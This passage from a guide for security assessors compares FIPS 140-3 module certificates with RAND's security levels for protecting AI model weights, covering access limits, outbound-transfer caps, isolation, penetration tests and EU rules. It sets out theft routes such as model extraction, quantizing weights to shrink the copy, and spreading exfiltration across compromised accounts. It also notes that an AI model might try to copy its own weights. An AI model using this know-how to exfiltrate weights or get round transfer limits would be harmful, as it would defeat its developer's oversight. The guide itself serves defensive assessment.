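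| Intruder on a serving machine | No, for the weights already loaded | Isolation, monitoring, outbound limits and penetration tests |
| Insider with decryption rights | Partly | Approval rules, access logs and a list of everyone with these rights |
| Cloud technician with physical access | Partly | Escorts, cameras, and memory protection that resists physical attack |
| Seized GPU tray | Partly | Proof that local drives are encrypted and that removal cuts the power |
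| Copying a model through its public interface | No | Query limits and detection of suspicious use |

Insiders and intruders get different ratings because an insider may still have to request the data key from the HSM, and the developer can log that request, while an intruder is already on a machine that contains the readable weights. Insiders can also take valuable material without defeating any encryption. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left the company with more than 500 documents related to chip design.

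The physical protections that the laboratory tested in a hardware security module (HSM) apply when a technician opens the module. They do not cover a technician who attaches a device to a server's memory, who could use an attack such as TEE.fail against confidential computing. If someone seizes a server tray and it loses power, the data in GPU memory is soon lost, but the drives keep their contents, so validated disk encryption helps protect them.

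Copying through the public interface can take two forms. In model extraction, the attacker uses chosen queries to calculate some of the weights. Researchers recovered one layer of a production language model this way in 2024. In distillation, the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. Encryption does not prevent either attack, because both use the answers the service normally returns.

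### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade how well a developer protects its weights, so they are more relevant to an assessor than the FIPS Levels. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and compiled the measures needed to stop them. A module certificate directly addresses only a handful of the 38, such as exploiting weak encryption or breaking into protected hardware.

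Each SL includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists those most relevant to encryption.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Encryption and key measures | What a certificate could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks | Correct use of approved encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | 256-bit encryption in storage, with keys in a key management system | Key storage and operator authentication |
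| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Separate machines for weights and keys, not shared with less secure uses | Protection of keys inside an HSM |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, with the weights' key generated and kept inside the protected environment | Key generation and storage, if they are inside the boundary |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative way to recover keys | A ban on key export |

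The example developer's design would not meet a literal reading of the SL4 measure. At SL4, RAND wants the key that encrypts the weights to exist only inside the protected environment where the model runs, but the example server gets the data key from an HSM elsewhere. An HSM is still a good way to meet SL2's requirement for key management.

RAND also says that the protected environment must resist physical attacks, and in 2024 it noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not. The code inside must be signed and audited, and must release only the model's answers. A certificate for the GPU's cryptography would not show that the developer's serving code released only those answers.

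SL5's ban on alternative ways to recover keys could rule out some of the backups that HSM owners keep in case a device fails. RAND accepts such drawbacks because it puts security ahead of availability at SL5. It also recommends developing HSM-like devices with an interface designed for machine learning. When RAND published the levels, it said SL5 was not yet achievable.

A developer that claims a security level (SL) should say what the level covers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report from RAND, uses WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights, the techniques used to build models. A developer might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2, so "we meet SL4" could apply only to its weights.

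### Why a FIPS Level does not convert into an SL

Using a Level 3 HSM does not put a developer at SL3, because a FIPS Level describes one module and an SL depends on the whole organisation. A developer that stored its wrapping key in a Level 4 HSM would still fail SL2 if it kept a readable copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop, because SL2 allows weights only on servers. Another developer could meet SL2's encryption measures without a validated module, because RAND specifies encryption strength and key management but does not require a certificate.

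The scales also assume different attackers. RAND's SL4 and SL5 are specifically about states. NIST says FIPS 140-3 is meant to help protect against adversaries such as "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors." The standard doesn't exclude states, but it doesn't match each Level to an attacker.

FIPS 140-1 also accounts for the value of the data, from low-value administrative records to million-dollar transfers and information that protects lives. An agency could use that range to choose a module, but would learn little from it about whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe an engineer with access to the weights.

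Certification can still matter on RAND's scale indirectly, through other standards that RAND recommends. At SL3, RAND recommends the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, or equivalent ones. SP 800-171 sets rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Its Revision 2 requires FIPS-validated cryptography when contractors use encryption to keep that information confidential, while Revision 3, from 2024, lets the organisation specify the type of cryptography. At SL4, RAND recommends controls equal to those of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is a US government programme for cloud services, which are also generally expected to use validated modules.

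A developer that applied Revision 2 literally to its weights would therefore need validated modules for the encryption. However, RAND presents its levels as a guide and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### Evidence for readable weights

No certificate covers the readable weights in the example, so the assessor has to look at the developer's other controls. The assessor can compare these controls with the specific figures in RAND's recommendations.

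#### Access control

The assessor should ask how many people can run their own code on the weights, read them directly or copy them. At SL3, RAND suggests limits of 100 people for running code with restricted output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies. At least two people should approve changes to sensitive code, and the assessor should test whether an administrator can bypass that rule.

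Some experts told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreement matters less if software lets researchers use a model without reading its weights.

#### Outbound transfer limits

RAND suggests that at SL3, researchers could run any code on the weights if the environment's total output stayed below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND also suggests limiting each researcher to 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts.

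If each account can take out 12 GB a year, fifty accounts could together take out 600 GB, or 60% of a 1 TB model. A thief could also halve the amount to copy by converting the weights from 8 bits to 4. One researcher would then need about 42 years to remove the model, but 50 compromised accounts would need ten months. An assessor should therefore ask for the limit on all accounts combined.

At SL4, hardware should limit the total data sent over all outbound connections to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 1 TB model, this allows 50 GB a year, or roughly 400 tokens per second at four bytes each, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits can work without harming legitimate use.

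A limit on outbound data is also easy to test. The assessor can put a large file of random data on a serving machine, try to send it out, and record how much leaves before the system blocks the transfer or someone responds to an alarm.

#### Isolation and monitoring

At SL3, machines that hold weights should not share hardware with less secure work or with other companies. At SL4, they should be physically separate from other systems, and every outside connection should pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. A network diagram is useful evidence, but the assessor should also scan the network for connections the diagram omits.

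For monitoring, the assessor should ask who reads the logs and whether an administrator can change them. RAND recommends uneditable logs starting at SL2, automatic detection of unusual activity starting at SL3, and hardware protection for the logs at SL4. The earlier laptop test also helps check monitoring, because if nobody noticed the tester's request for the data key, they might not notice a thief's.

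#### Physical security and penetration tests

RAND's SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the machines, frequent searches for intruders, and regular searches for unauthorised devices. At SL4, one or two people should not be able to reach the machines without further approval. An assessor should see access records for the data centre that runs the model, because a tour of a better-protected site would show little about that data centre's security.

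Penetration testers try to break in as an attacker would. A test of the company's website provides almost no evidence about the security of its weights, so the assessor should read the test's scope before its results. At SL3, RAND calls for a highly skilled outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. At SL4, the team should have experience dealing with foreign intelligence services. Testers should also start inside the protected area and look for ways to get data out.

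RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights secure even if all the others fail. In the example, the HSM may be part of one layer for the stored files, but it can't count as a layer for the weights on a running server.

### What developers have published

Public statements are a useful starting point but rarely give enough detail for a finding. When Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of approved programs for employees' devices, and early limits on outbound bandwidth. These controls address readable weights more directly than a module certificate does. To rely on them, an assessor would still need the actual bandwidth limit, the connections it covers, and test results.

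The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND security levels for models that reach particular capabilities. These recommendations are not evidence that Google has reached those levels. Developers revise such frameworks, so an assessor should use the current edition.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below that. She noted that no one had stated these levels publicly. The estimate is also more than a year old, so it can't replace evidence from a particular company.

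General wording can make protection sound more complete than it is. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists weight encryption among the security measures in an example framework for developers. A company could adopt this wording without specifying which copies of the weights it encrypts or who holds the keys, and an assessor would still have to find out.

### What the EU code and other rules require

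The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that developers can show compliance in other ways and that enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

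The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign up agree to several measures for weights they haven't released:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encrypt weights in storage and transit as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a trusted platform module (TPM);
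- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents permanently;
- use confidential computing with attestation "as appropriate";
- restrict physical access to data centres and inspect them regularly.

None of these measures requires FIPS validation. The example developer's AES-256 encryption meets the Code's specified strength, but its keys are in HSMs instead of TPMs. The Code allows a developer to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and an HSM should be easy to justify. The developer would have to explain the change in its report to the EU's AI Office.

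The three fine-tuning copies would be harder to justify, because the Code also aims to prevent unauthorised access to stored weights. The assessor can compare the developer's register with the inventory from the first test. The developer's report to the AI Office should also include any available outside security reviews, but the public may see only a summary.

The Code's signatories have to name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include at least insiders and a non-state group with resources comparable to those of about ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and major existing cyberattack tools. That group closely matches RAND's description of the outside attackers at SL3. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of storage. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less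 capable than one whose weights are already public.

Other rules also leave the choice of module to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not to use FIPS-validated modules. The NSA guidance and the draft *SL5 Standard* don't require validated modules for weight storage either. A developer can therefore follow most of these rules without a FIPS certificate, and having certificates doesn't mean it meets the rules.

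### A model finding

A good finding names the certified parts, says where their protection ends and describes the remaining risk. For the example developer, it could read:

> AES-256 encrypts all 40 known stored copies of the main model, but three can be decrypted without separate permission to use the key. HSMs validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 (certificate 5329) protect the wrapping key, but they do not protect the weights while the model runs. The weights are then readable on 1,000 servers, and the developer has shown no FIPS validation for those servers' GPUs. An intruder on one server could copy the whole model, and stolen credentials are enough to obtain a data key. The assessor did not test limits on outbound data or physical security. The evidence does not show that the weights are protected against insiders or states. The developer's management must fix or formally accept these risks.
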